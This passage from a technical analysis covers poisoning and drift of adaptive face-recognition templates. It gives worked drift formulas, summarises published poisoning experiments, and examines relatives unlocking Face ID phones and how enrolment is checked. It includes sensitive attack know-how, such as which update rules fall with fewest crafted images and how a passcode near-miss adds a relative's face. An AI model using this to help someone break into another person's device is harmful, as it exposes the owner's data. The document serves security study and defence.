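A typical distance of 1 would take 400 such steps. The 0.22 could also be in any direction. If all directions in a 512-dimensional space were equally likely, the movement towards Clara would typically be about 0.01, a hundredth of what aligned steps achieve. Pictures of a face vary mostly in a few ways, such as head angle and lighting, so the true figure is probably higher, but it is unlikely to come near 1.

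The owner's everyday pictures move the average less than the random steps above. Those steps start from wherever the average currently is, whereas pictures of Anna scatter around a centre that stays fixed, apart from ageing and other changes in appearance. If her pictures typically lie 0.5 from that centre, the average with the same window of ten strays from it by about 0.11 and shows no trend, however long the system runs.

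The formula also shows how strongly the owner's near-duplicates protect a growing window. Ninety extra pictures of Anna at her desk raise n from 10 to 100, which increases the minimum in the worked example from 64 images to 639.

In a fixed window that drops its oldest samples, ten of these desk pictures replace the whole enrolment and move the average to where they lie, say 0.40 from its old position. A picture of Anna that was 0.60 from the old average, in the opposite direction, is now 1.00 away, so the phone refuses it. If the desk pictures lie in Clara's direction, she is now 0.85 from the average and can unlock the phone without any attack having taken place.

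A window that discards the stored sample nearest to the new one avoids this crowding, since a near-duplicate then replaces the sample it resembles. Kloft and Laskov tested such a window against directed attack samples, using artificial data with 100 stored points and up to 100 dimensions. The drift grew in proportion to the number of attack samples, and faster with more dimensions. The window was about as hard to shift as a growing one when there were few dimensions, but easier to shift than an average-out window when there were many, which is discouraging for embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

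### Which way the assumptions bias the counts

Most of the assumptions make the calculated counts lower than a real attack would need. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's template, both thresholds and the update policy, and describe this as the worst case. An attacker without this knowledge cannot tell where the edge of the acceptance region is or exactly which direction to shift the template. Roli and colleagues compared the two cases and found that the attacker who knew everything needed fewer images.

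The second assumption, that the attacker controls the embedding exactly, is the hardest to defend. Lovisotto and colleagues point out that someone in front of a camera controls only what the camera sees, and that pose, light and sensor noise also affect the embedding. Some images will therefore fall outside the permitted region. The formulas count only accepted images, so if the system refuses half of what the attacker presents, 20 accepted images take 40 attempts. Refusals are also risky for her. Face ID, for instance, asks for the PIN after five failed attempts.

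The geometry of the embeddings also slows the attacker. The best attack follows a straight line, but when embeddings lie on a sphere, as FaceNet's do, the points on that line may not correspond to any image. Kloft and Laskov had the same difficulty with their web requests and used approximations. Against the window that discards the nearest sample, their attacks on real traffic progressed at about half the average-out rate. The attacks still succeeded after overwriting at most 35% of the stored samples, because the malicious requests lay very close to the boundary.

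Leaving out the owner's updates also generally makes the count too low, because the owner's images usually pull the average back. The size of the error depends on whether the attacker can fit the attack images between two of the owner's.

The formula can also overestimate the number of images needed, depending on how the system discards samples. Kloft and Laskov treat a window that drops its oldest sample as essentially equivalent to average-out. Drift still grows in proportion to the number of images in the long run, but it is faster. During an attack the oldest sample lies behind the average, so removing it moves the average forward, in addition to the movement caused by the new image. Suppose that in the worked example none of the ten enrolled images lies further towards the target than the others. Then the average reaches the target after 13 images instead of the 20 given by the formula,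 and the attacker gets in after eight instead of ten. Over long distances each image moves the average by 2d/(n + 1), nearly twice the formula's d/n. nD/d is therefore too high to serve as a minimum for a system that keeps its latest n images, such as the one in Roli and colleagues' test.

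## What the poisoning experiments measured

The drift formulas assume that an attacker can place every embedding exactly at the edge of the acceptance region. Between 2012 and 2021, several groups tested poisoning attacks on real recognition software, nearly always in simulation, and measured how often the system then accepted the attacker. In the earliest tests, the system came to accept the attacker instead of the owner. In the main test on neural networks, it usually ended up accepting both.

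### The attacker takes the owner's place

Biggio and colleagues published the first test on faces in 2012. They photographed 40 people with a webcam, 60 times each, in two sessions about two weeks apart with different lighting and expressions. They used ten images per person for the template, ten to set the thresholds, and the other 40 to measure the results. Each person then played the attacker against each of the others, giving 1,560 attacker-target pairs.

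Their software used principal component analysis, an older method than the neural networks described so far. It represents a picture as the average face plus a mixture of standard patterns of light and dark, and uses the amount of each pattern as the embedding. It performed poorly under the changes in lighting and expression, and even without an attack it rejected several owners more than half the time. The update threshold, at a FAR of zero, was also less strict than it sounds, because the researchers had only 390 images of other people to measure it with.

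With a fixed window of ten, the attacker accept rate started at about 1%, reached 10–20% after five crafted samples and approached 50% for most victims after ten. An owner would have noticed little at first, because the false rejection rate hardly changed during the first five samples. After ten, it had risen considerably for most victims, and the system accepted the attacker much more often than the owner. Most attacks took 10 to 20 samples to replace the victim's average with the attacker's.

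The paper uses "FAR" for the attacker accept rate, which is the share of an attacker's own images that the system accepted. Each simulation had one attacker, and the rate is averaged over 39 simulations per victim. A rise from 1% to 50% therefore doesn't mean that the system has begun to accept half of all strangers, because the researchers did not measure what happened to people who took no part in the attack. The average also doesn't show how attackers differed. A rate of 50% could mean that every attacker got in on half of their attempts, or that half of the attackers always got in and the rest never did.

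With a growing window, the attacks took many more samples. The attacker accept rate was lower after the same number of samples, though still well above its starting value. When both tests were repeated with five enrolled images instead of ten, attackers reached almost the same rates with half as many samples, as the formulas predict.

These attackers knew the victim's template and both thresholds. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems that store several templates per person, to other ways of comparing faces and to attackers who know less. The attack still succeeded. However, according to Lovisotto and colleagues, the less informed attacker started from an unusually good picture, the test image closest to the victim's average. An attacker with a single photograph from a social network could not count on it being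 that close.

An attacker who doesn't know the template seems to need only modestly more samples, though the evidence is thin. *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) gives an example with five enrolled images in which a fully informed attacker uses nine samples to replace the victim's average. In a similar example by Roli and colleagues, an attacker who had only a picture resembling the template used 14.

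Lovisotto and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to the early attacks, which relied on holding printed faces up to the camera. Anyone who can get a print past the liveness check could simply use a photograph of the victim. This is a good objection if the attacker wants to get in only once. For repeated access, poisoning has an advantage because a print has to pass the liveness check every time, whereas a poisoned template keeps accepting the attacker's real face even after the manufacturer improves the check.

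### The attacker joins the owner

If a phone keeps rejecting its owner, she will probably enrol again, which also removes the attacker's samples. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore looked for an attack that would leave the owner's access intact. They tested it on three neural networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50) with photographs of 500 people from a public collection. They used 100 of these people to set the thresholds, divided the other 400 into attackers and victims, and drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs at random. Each template started with ten images and used a growing window.

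The attacker knew the network, the comparison rule and the threshold but not the template, and she had only one photograph of the victim. The crafted images were photographs of the attacker with coloured glasses added digitally. The glasses moved each image's embedding partway towards the victim's.

An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without the glasses. For FaceNet, the shares of successful pairs were:

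| Comparison rule | Weighting of samples | After 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | equal | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Centroid | recent images count more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| One-class support vector machine | equal | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| One-class support vector machine | recent images count more | 10% | 49% | 73% |
| Nearest-sample | equal | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Nearest-sample | recent images count more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

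These figures include attempts in which the system rejected the crafted image. They are also shares of pairs, so we cannot compare the 77% directly with the 50% in the 2012 experiment, which was an average share of images.

The rules ranked in the order the geometry would suggest. Under the nearest-sample rule, one well-placed image was enough in theory to let Clara into Anna's phone. In the experiment, one image was enough for 40% of pairs and three for 93%, so an attacker with imperfect control over the embedding usually needed no more than two extra images. Under the centroid rule with a growing window, the formula gave a minimum of five images for Clara. In the experiment, three were seldom enough and ten usually were. The other two networks gave the same order. After three injections with equal weights, the success rate was 19–20% with the centroid rule, 42–54% with the support vector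 machine and 95–98% with the nearest-sample rule.

Under the centroid rule, giving more weight to recent images raised the attacker's success after three injections from 9% to 55%. A designer who wants the template to follow a new beard quickly would choose this kind of weighting. With the support vector machine, the weighting helped the attacker early on but lowered success after ten injections on all three networks. Lovisotto and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

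The thresholds in this experiment were much looser than those of a phone. The researchers set each one at the EER, which was between 0.9% and 3.0%, so before any attack the system wrongly accepted roughly one to three of every hundred images of strangers, compared with fewer than one in 100,000 for Windows Hello. A stricter threshold means a smaller radius, so the attacker needs more steps. If the radius in the example with Anna and Clara were 0.60 instead of 0.90, one image at the edge would no longer be enough to let Clara in under the nearest-sample rule, but two would. The success rates after one and three injections would therefore probably be lower for a product with a strict threshold, although a stricter threshold alone would not stop the attack.

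### Attacking with the wrong network

An attacker may not know which network a product contains, so Lovisotto and colleagues crafted images with one network and used them against another. They added a fourth network, a version of FaceNet with the same architecture but different training photographs.

When the two networks did not match, between 5% and 30% of attacks succeeded after ten attempts, depending on the networks and the comparison rule. The average across all mismatched combinations was about 14%, compared with about 90% when the networks matched. Lovisotto and colleagues describe the drop as tenfold in most cases, but the drop between these averages is closer to sixfold.

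Each network learns to arrange faces differently, so a pattern that moves an embedding far in one network may hardly move it in another. Sharing an architecture did little to help attacks transfer when the networks were trained differently. Images crafted with the original FaceNet succeeded in 22–27% of attacks on the retrained version, and attacks in the opposite direction succeeded only 9–14% of the time.

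For 85% of pairs, the attack failed because the attacker never produced an image that the system would accept. For another 2%, the system accepted some images, but too few to complete the attack within ten attempts. Once the system accepted a crafted image, the attack usually succeeded. This suggests that the update rule does little to keep the success rate low, and that a defender who relies on that low rate is relying on the attacker not knowing the network.

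The 14% could be too high or too low for a real attack. The simulated attacker could test images on the target system with other people's templates to learn how close to the victim an image had to be. A real attacker without that practice would presumably succeed less often. But the researchers tailored the images to a single network, and they expected images designed to work across several networks to transfer better.

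### Whether other people get in too

Lovisotto and colleagues measured the usual false acceptance rate (FAR), using pictures of people who were neither the attacker nor the victim. Both the FAR and the false rejection rate (FRR) hardly changed during the attacks, apart from a small rise in the FAR with the support vector machine. So acceptance widened towards the attacker, while strangers in general had about the same chance of being accepted as before.

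A ball of fixed size can move to include a second person without excluding the first. Suppose that all of Anna's embeddings are at one point on the sphere and all of the attacker's are at another, at right angles to it. The two points are 1.41 apart, and the radius under the centroid rule is 0.96. If the template contains ten samples from each point, its average is 0.71 from both, so the system accepts both women. A stranger at right angles to both is 1.22 from this average. She was 1.41 from the average of Anna's samples alone, so the region has moved closer to her, but she is still well outside it.

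The picture explains why the owner fared so differently in the two sets of experiments, although real faces scatter and the crafted images lie somewhere between the two people. In a growing window, Anna's ten original samples remain and limit how far the average moves. A fixed window discards them, so the average moves all the way to the attacker, 1.41 away from Anna. According to Lovisotto and colleagues, the FRR in the 2013 experiments rose above 40% after five injected samples and above 90% after ten. Those templates started with only five images and discarded the oldest, so five injections removed every picture of the owner.

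The finding on other people has two limits. First, the experiment can't rule out a rise in FAR that would matter on a phone. If the FAR starts near 1%, a rise of 0.01 percentage points would be invisible in a graph, yet it would be a hundred times Apple's figure of one in a million for Face ID. Second, the experiment tested people in general. Someone who resembles the attacker, such as her sister, would benefit from the same samples, but accepting the sister would barely change a FAR averaged over many strangers.

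### Images that bypass the update threshold

Acceptance can widen for many people when the attack has a different purpose and the system does not check new images against the template. In *Fishy Faces*, Garofalo, Rimmer and colleagues (2018) attacked a system that combined FaceNet with a support vector machine. They added one crafted image to the data used to train the support vector machine to recognise a user's face. The most successful attacks produced an authentication error above 50%.

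A related thesis, Garofalo (2018), in *Exploring poisoning attacks against a face recognition system*, gives more detail for another network, OpenFace, with a one-class support vector machine. One setting of this method limits the share of the owner's training images that the boundary may leave outside. Garofalo varied this limit and the number of training images, then added one malicious sample designed to cause as many errors as possible:

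| Training images | Error before and after, limit of 5% | Error before and after, limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5% → 41.0% | 3.6% → 6.4% |
| 50 | 2.8% → 35.1% | 2.6% → 3.7% |
| 70 | 2.7% → 24.7% | 1.9% → 2.6% |
| 90 | 2.2% → 15.8% | 1.6% → 2.0% |

The error here is the share of all decisions that were wrong, so it includes both refusals of the owner and acceptances of other people. Most of the 41% error must have come from acceptances. Each test set had about 500 images, at most about 60 of them of the owner, so refusing all of those would have produced an error of only 12%. To reach 41%, the system must also have accepted at least a third of the images of other people.

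A single sample did widen acceptance here, which fits the small rise in FAR that Lovisotto and colleagues saw with the same type of boundary. But Garofalo's attacker was trying to cause errors in general and could put a sample straight into the training data, and the test set contained nine other people. An update threshold might well reject such an unusual sample.

The right-hand column understates how much the defence could inconvenience the owner, because of how errors are counted. A limit of 20% permits a boundary that excludes up to a fifth of the owner's training images. If the system also refused a fifth of her test images, she would find it tiresome to use, but the error would rise by only about two percentage points because so few of the test images are hers.

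Cole, Newman and Lin (2021), in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*, simulated an attacker who intercepts a victim's registration with an online service and replaces some of the ten photographs with ordinary, uncrafted pictures of himself. The system again combined FaceNet with a support vector machine. When half of the photographs were the attacker's, the system recognised him as the victim more than 90% of the time in both of the photo collections tested. It still recognised the victim and the other enrolled users.

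In one version of the test, the researchers chose attackers who looked very similar to the victim, such as a brother, but these attackers had no significant advantage over ones chosen at random. The system had nothing to compare the photographs with at enrolment, so it accepted a stranger's as easily as a brother's. This result should not carry over to template updates, where a look-alike has an advantage because an image must first resemble the template.

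Cole and colleagues also tested a commercial face authentication app. A woman enrolled her face, a man then enrolled his on the same account, and afterwards both could log in. This was the only one of these tests in which real people stood in front of a camera, but it involved one pair and an open second enrolment. The result shows that the app did not check whether all its enrolment images showed the same person, but the test did not measure drift through updates.

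### Typing patterns and fingerprints

*Transforming animals in a cyber-behavioral biometric menagerie with Frog-Boiling attacks* (Wang, Serwadda and colleagues, 2012) describes an attack that poisons the templates of systems that recognise people by the rhythm of their typing. The attacker submits artificial typing that at first resembles the user's, then changes it little by little towards a chosen target. Wang (2020) explains in a dissertation that the samples also contain random variation, which makes the gradual trend harder for the system to detect. People's typing varies more from one occasion to the next than their fingerprints do, so such changes are harder to distinguish from normal variation.

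The systems' EERs ranged from 9.9% to 18.9% before the attack and, depending on the target, from 19.1% to 63.6% afterwards. An EER of 63.6% is worse than chance. At that setting, the system rejects 63.6% of the owner's attempts and accepts 63.6% of the impostors', because the template now matches someone else better than it matches its owner.

A deployed system would not necessarily accept that many impostors. The EER is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, and that threshold can change after the attack. A system that kept its old threshold might accept fewer impostors and refuse the owner more often, or the reverse. A rising EER therefore shows that the template separates people less well, but not whether acceptance has widened.

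Poisoning can also aim to keep the owner out. *LOPA* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who submits only slightly altered versions of the victim's own fingerprint to a system that updates its templates. The stored fingerprints drifted until the system refused the real fingers, and the average rate at which it accepted them fell by 42.86%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to feeding a system near-duplicates, and its main effect was that the owners lost access. However, the alterations followed a deliberate direction, which an owner's ordinary repeat scans would not. Fingerprint matching also relies on the positions of small ridge features rather than on a neural network embedding. The percentage therefore does not apply to faces, although the centroid rule allows the same kind of lockout.

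### What nobody has tested

No one seems to have published a test of template poisoning on face recognition networks from 2025 or 2026. Recent research on poisoning in face recognition has mainly been about hidden responses trained into the network. The figures above therefore come from older networks, most often FaceNet, which dates from 2015.

Newer networks could change the numbers in either direction. One that separates people more cleanly can work with a smaller radius, so an attacker would need more steps. But the comparison and update rules work the same way with any network, so templates could still drift. Nobody has measured the balance between these effects.

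It also seems that no one has published a demonstration of the complete attack on a current phone. The largest experiment used software to add the glasses to existing photographs and had no liveness check. Other researchers had already fooled face recognition with real printed glasses, but Lovisotto and colleagues point out that poisoning is harder than a single impersonation, because each image must be a suitable distance from the template. Some phones also capture infrared and depth images, in which a coloured pattern may look quite different or disappear.

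How long the access would last is just as uncertain. The two main experiments added only attack samples to the template, whereas a phone in daily use would keep adding pictures of its owner. In a fixed window, the owner's pictures would gradually replace the attacker's samples unless the attacker returned often enough to add more.

Biggio and colleagues used every possible pair of attacker and victim, and Lovisotto and colleagues drew their pairs at random, so attackers were not selected for resembling their victims. Neither experiment tested a sibling who repeatedly presents her own face to the victim's phone.

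## Look-alikes and relatives: mistaken updates in everyday use

Anna's template can shift toward Clara's face without crafted images and without either woman intending it. If the phone accepts Clara's face once by chance and stores the picture, the template becomes slightly closer to her face, and her next attempt is more likely to succeed.

### How one lucky match leads to the next

Suppose the phone uses the centroid rule with a fixed window of ten and a radius of 0.90 for both acceptance and updates. Clara's pictures are typically 1.25 from Anna's average, but light and camera angle make the distance vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the distances follow a bell curve, about one picture in a hundred falls within the radius. Each of these pictures moves the average by roughly 0.09. For simplicity, we assume the average moves straight towards Clara and Anna adds nothing in the meantime.

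| Clara's pictures in the template | Her typical distance | Share of her pictures accepted | Average attempts until the next acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1% | 102 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 4% | 24 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 13% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 30% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 53% | 2 |

Clara needs about 137 attempts to get four pictures into the template, and 102 of them come before the first mistaken update. A stricter update threshold delays that first update. With an update radius of 0.80, only one in about 740 of her pictures would enter the template at the start.

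In practice Anna also keeps unlocking her phone. Ten of her updates after Clara's first one would shrink the shift from 0.09 to about 0.03 and bring Clara's chance of being accepted back below 2%. Contamination therefore builds up most easily when a relative tries many times in one evening. A cousin who visits at Christmas will rarely get past the first two rows of the table.

Under the nearest-sample rule, one such accident is enough: nearly all of Clara's later pictures match her stored one until the window discards it.

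Clara's pictures vary as randomly as Anna's, but around a different face, so the accepted ones all shift the template in the same direction. She causes this consistent shift without the planning an attacker would need.

### Experiments on mistaken updates

In *Biometric Template Update*, Marcialis, Rattani and Roli (2008) report what they describe as the first experiment on how update errors affect the performance of a face verification system. They write that these errors occur at any update threshold, and that impostors' images in the template may quickly degrade performance.

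The update threshold is commonly set at a FAR of zero, and *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* reports that updating under such a conservative threshold has proved effective for many biometrics. Mistaken updates can still occur, because a FAR of zero describes only the images the designer used to set the threshold. If the threshold sits just above the highest of 390 impostor scores, the number Biggio and colleagues had, the next impostor image from the same group still has about a 1 in 391 chance of exceeding it. A sibling from outside that group could have a far higher chance.

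*A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (Orrù, Marcialis and Roli, 2019) describes how the errors build up. The first images a system adds differ only slightly from the enrolled ones, for example in lighting. Later additions are further from the enrolled images and include strong facial expressions. At that distance, one person's images overlap with other people's, so the system starts adding the wrong faces to the template.

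They tested this on three photo collections of 59, 187 and 16 people, using three neural networks and one older method to represent the faces. They split the photographs at random into seven batches: one for enrolment, five for successive updates and one for testing. In the main results, each template could hold six images, or four in the smallest collection.

Two of their methods kept the images nearest the middle of each person's template. With these, the share of impostors' images stayed close to zero through all five updates. Another method kept the images furthest apart and let in many impostors. All three had the same limit on template size, so the difference came from which images they kept. This is a problem for designers, because they update templates to cover more variety. In the smallest collection, made up of uncontrolled pictures from the web, only the first two methods never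 had a higher EER than a system without updates.

In one respect, the experiment made mistaken updates less likely than they would be on a phone. The software assigned each new image to whichever enrolled person it resembled most, so if Clara had been enrolled too, most of her pictures would have gone to her own template. A phone with only Anna enrolled cannot make that comparison. Each person in the experiment also supplied the same number of images per batch, whereas a phone owner's brother might pick up the phone twenty times in an afternoon.

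Orrù and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, no real face verification product had adopted self-updating, partly because of the impostor problem. But Apple had launched Face ID with something very similar two years earlier.

The risk also differs between owners, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose a system has a FAR of 1%, but 90 of its 100 owners have a rate of 0.1% and the other ten, whose faces are unusually easy to mistake for someone else's, have a rate of 9.1%. If ten other people each try an owner's phone once, the chance that at least one gets in is about 1% for most owners and 61% for the other ten. Biometrics researchers call people who are easy to imitate "lambs". In an adaptive system, each mistaken acceptance of a lamb's look-alike can lead to a mistaken update, which makes the lamb even easier to imitate.

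### What Face ID stores, and for how long

Apple describes two ways that Face ID adds to the enrolled data. In one, Face ID may keep the new embedding after a successful match, if the quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further matches before discarding it.

The other kind of update follows a failed match. If the score was above a certain lower threshold and the user immediately enters the passcode, Face ID takes another picture and adds its embedding to the enrolled data. It discards this addition after a finite number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching against it or resets Face ID. Apple does not give the lower threshold or either number of matches.

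The passcode route has a looser threshold for updates than for unlocking, because it admits a face that the phone has just refused. In the example above, suppose near misses extend to a distance of 1.10. About 16% of Clara's pictures would then be close enough for an update, compared with 1% without the passcode, so she would avoid most of the long wait in the table's first row. An unrelated friend whose pictures typically lie 1.40 from Anna's average would qualify only about 2% of the time. The distances are invented, and Apple does not disclose how Face ID compares a new embedding with several stored ones, but any system with a near-miss rule should favour relatives over unrelated people.

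Apple's description mentions no check on the second picture. If Clara nearly matches and Anna leans over to type the passcode for her, the camera could capture either of them.

Apple also does not say whether a match that depends on added data can lead to a further addition. If it can, Clara could renew her access by using the phone. Otherwise, the phone will stop unlocking for her once the count runs out, and she will need the passcode again.

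### Three explanations for an unexpected unlock

When Apple released the iPhone X, the first phone with Face ID, in November 2017, several families found that a relative of the owner could unlock it. Adaptation is one explanation. But the relative may also resemble the owner closely enough to match even a good template, or the owner may have enrolled badly, so that the template represents her poorly and happens to lie near the relative's face. These explanations predict different things:

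| Explanation | The relative's first attempt | Later attempts | After the owner enrols again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resemblance | may succeed | succeed about as often | succeed about as often |
| Poor enrolment | may succeed | succeed about as often | succeed less often if the new enrolment is better |
| Adaptation | usually fails | succeed more and more often | fail again |

Every case requires some resemblance. Apple says that false matches are more likely for twins and siblings who look like the user, and for children under 13, whose distinct facial features may not have fully developed. The probability rises further for both groups when the phone allows unlocking with a mask. Apple gives no figures for these higher probabilities.

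### The brothers with the passcode

Cult of Mac's *Siblings claim they fooled Face ID on iPhone X* quotes a developer, Rinat Khanov, whose brother had set up Face ID on his own phone. Khanov used the phone for a few hours, unlocking it with the passcode, and Face ID gradually began to recognise him. It did not start to recognise an unrelated friend who used the phone in the same way.

This is the most informative of the 2017 cases because it includes the friend, whom the phone should also have accepted if typing the passcode were enough. The difference is expected under Apple's procedure, because an unrelated face would seldom score high enough to count as a near miss. However, Khanov's own account is the only evidence for the case. He doesn't give the number of attempts for himself or the friend, or say who went first. He also doesn't mention a new enrolment, which would have shown whether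 his access ended when the added data was gone.

A different pair of brothers posted a video on Reddit that turned out to be misleading. According to MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins*, Face ID refused the second brother at first and then accepted him when he put on black-rimmed glasses. In a follow-up video, the brothers revealed that he had entered the passcode several times after failed attempts, and that Face ID began to accept him only after that. The glasses may still have helped by making his face similar enough to the enrolled one for a near miss. MacRumors also mentions two half-brothers who could both unlock one iPhone X, but it does not report whether anyone had entered a passcode beforehand, so that case could fit any row of the table.

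### The ten-year-old and his mother's phone

Ten-year-old Ammar Malik unlocked his mother's iPhone X at a glance just after she had set it up, so adaptation cannot explain his first unlock. His father doubted that resemblance could explain it either. Korosec (2017), in *Mom’s iPhone X Unlocked by 10-Year-Old’s Face*, reports his objections that the boy was no twin, that his face was smaller than his mother's, and that the shapes of their faces did not match "at least to human eyes". That qualification weakens his argument, since two faces that look different to a parent can still have similar embeddings. Apple also warns that false matches are more likely in Ammar's age group.

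A reporter from Wired suggested that the mother enrol again. She did, and her son could no longer unlock the phone. MacRumors reported that she enrolled a third time a few hours later, in the same indoor, night-time lighting as the first, and he could unlock it again.

This sequence suggests that the enrolment made the difference, because neither the mother's face nor the boy's had changed between one evening and the next attempt. The evidence that lighting was responsible is weaker. If conditions made no difference and one of the three enrolments happened to keep him out, there would still be a one-in-three chance that it was the middle one. Face ID also uses infrared images and, according to Apple, works in total darkness, so poor visible light should matter less than it would for an ordinary camera. The mother may equally have held the phone at a different angle or distance.

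Face ID may have adapted to Ammar later. Trusted Reviews' *A 10-year-old tricked Face ID into unlocking his mum’s iPhone X* reports that after the third enrolment, he succeeded in two of his first six attempts and then consistently, as the phone "appeared to learn his features". MacRumors concluded that Face ID had never adjusted to him, because nobody had entered the passcode after a failed attempt. That doesn't follow, because the site quoted Apple's paper only from the word "Conversely" onwards, leaving out what Face ID may do after a successful match. After either of those first two successes, Face ID could have kept his embedding for a while without a passcode.

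Adaptation would produce a rise from two successes in six attempts to consistent success. If his chance had stayed at one in three, the probability of even five successes in a row would have been 1 in 243. But neither account gives the number of attempts behind "consistently", and he may have found an angle that worked.

Ammar unlocked his father's phone once but could not do so again, so a single accepted picture was not enough to give him lasting access to it. This is evidence against a strong effect, but Face ID may not have kept that picture, since it keeps only those of sufficient quality, and perhaps not all of those.

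The most likely explanation for the mother's phone accepting the boy is that a poor enrolment put him near the edge of the acceptance region, and a small amount of adaptation may then have brought him inside it. Neither step requires a change in the threshold.

All of these families made the news because Face ID unlocked the phone for a relative. Relatives whom it kept refusing had little reason to post a video, so these cases cannot show how often mistaken updates happen.

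### What a retained match adds to the passcode

iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* argues that the brothers trained the system instead of tricking it, and that anyone with the passcode already has more access than a face match provides, including the ability to reset Face ID. The argument is sound as long as the passcode stays the same.

Suppose Anna lends Clara her phone for a weekend, with the passcode, and changes the passcode on Monday. Clara's face data may still be in the template, because Apple does not list a passcode change among the events that remove added data. Anna cannot check, because only the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the phone's hardware, can access the template. If the data is still there, Clara could keep unlocking the phone until Face ID discards it or Anna resets Face ID.

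That access is narrower than what the passcode gave her. Apple always requires the passcode for erasing the phone, updating its software, installing configuration profiles, and viewing or changing the passcode settings. The phone also requires it after a restart or after more than 48 hours without being unlocked. That requirement keeps Clara out only until Anna next types the new passcode. Face ID then works again, including for Clara if the phone still has her face data.

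iMore's argument does not cover Ammar at all, because he got in without the passcode. For someone like him, a retained match would add access that he had no other way of getting. His father's example, as Trusted Reviews quotes it, was an app on his mother's phone with which he could order ice cream whenever he liked.

### Phones and computers in late 2026

Apple's published account of how Face ID updates its stored data predates the iPhone 18 Pro. *Apple adds supplemental image processing to iPhone 18 Pro Face ID* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Apple disclosed in September 2026 that Face ID on that phone uses an additional source of image data for matching. AppleInsider's *Supplemental image data used in Face ID authentication on iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) suggests that this may speed up matching. The extra data could also help to separate siblings, depending on how Face ID uses it. A change in matching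 does not show whether the phone still follows the old rules for storing new data, so the 2017 cases are a poor guide to how this model would treat a brother who knows the passcode.

The iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, lacks the sensors for Face ID. In November 2026, Apple added face unlocking through the ordinary front camera in a test version of iOS 27.3. *Apple brings camera-based Face ID to iPhone Duo* (Simons, 2026) calls this feature Face ID, but a report quoted in *iOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) explicitly says it is not. Apple's update procedure and one-in-a-million figure are for Face ID, so they may not apply to the Duo.

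To enrol, the owner looks at the camera and moves their face up, down, left and right. None of the reports that Tsai quotes says whether the template changes after that, and no Apple document seems to either. An owner therefore cannot tell whether a relative's repeated use affects the template or, if so, when the added data would expire.

Apple has limited what a mistaken match on the Duo can do. A face match only unlocks the phone, and payments and saved passwords need a fingerprint or the passcode. After 45 minutes of inactivity, unlocking also needs one of these. These limits would not remove a relative's data from a template. Simons considers camera-based unlocking inherently less secure than Face ID with its dedicated sensors, so look-alikes may well get in more often.

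Most Android phones with camera-based unlocking have similar limits on what a face can authorise. Simons names Google's Pixel phones as the only major exception, since their owners can also use face unlock to make purchases and log in to apps. A relative mistaken for the owner could therefore do more damage on a Pixel than on a Samsung phone. This comparison doesn't show whether Google or Samsung updates the template, since a phone that allows purchases could still keep its template fixed.

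Microsoft's "Improve recognition" option on Windows computers requires the user to sign in first, so a child who glances at the camera cannot change the template that way. A relative who knows the PIN could still add a scan of their own face, on purpose or because they thought the option was meant for them too.

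## Checking images at enrolment: duplicates, look-alikes and blended faces

In some systems, a template changes only when someone adds an image, as when a receptionist uploads staff photographs for an office door or a passport office files a new portrait at each renewal. The template does not drift between enrolments, but the system will accept Clara as Anna if somebody files Clara's picture under Anna's name. The system's security therefore depends on who may enrol images and how they check them.

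### What extra images per person change

In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) used police photographs of 12,926 Black men. They enrolled one to four images of each man, then searched the database with newer pictures of 2,123 men, with and without those men's own images in it. They had chosen the fixed threshold of 0.495 using sharp pictures and two enrolled images per man.

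| Images per man | Men found, sharp picture | Men found, low-resolution picture | Absent men wrongly matched, sharp picture | Threshold that balances the errors, sharp picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 22.8% | 0.2% | 0.455 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 33.0% | 0.2% | 0.495 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 39.8% | 0.3% | 0.515 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 43.7% | 0.3% | 0.519 |

Extra images helped most when the new picture was poor. False matches hardly rose, since 0.1% of 2,123 men is about two people. The drawback is clearer in the last column, where the threshold that balances the two errors rises with each extra image. An operator who sets the threshold with one image per person and later enrols four therefore has a looser system than intended.

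Picture quality mattered far more than the number of images. The experiment also used artificially degraded pictures and the same number of images of each man, whereas real databases hold many pictures of some people and one of others.

Larger tests provide little evidence about extra images. NIST's one-to-many test still searches 12 million people, according to an August report by IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a participant. One version of the test in NIST (2019) held 26.1 million images of 12 million people. NIST suspended searches of databases with multiple images per person because they took too much computing, and kept the version with one image per person (NIST, 2021).

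Extra images can also help judge whether a match is genuine. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* looks at where the best match's other images rank in the search. If the match is correct, they usually rank near the top too. If a different person matched because of a similar beard or the same lighting, that person's other images tend to rank much lower. The method worked with newer networks even on blurred pictures, but much less well with FaceNet.

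Near-duplicates would probably undermine this test, though the study did not try them. If Anna's four images were taken within the same minute, they show the same expression and lighting, so a stranger who resembles one of them resembles all four, and the false match looks genuine.

### Redundant images, mixed records and double records

A database can hold too many similar pictures of Anna, pictures of someone else under her name, or Anna under two names. Each needs a different response:

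| What the database holds | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of Anna under her name | Usually little change in who gets in | Keep the best one and ask for a more varied picture |
| Clara's pictures under Anna's name | Clara can pass as Anna | Remove them and find out how they got there |
| Anna under two names | Anna can pass as two people | Correct a clerical error, or investigate fraud |

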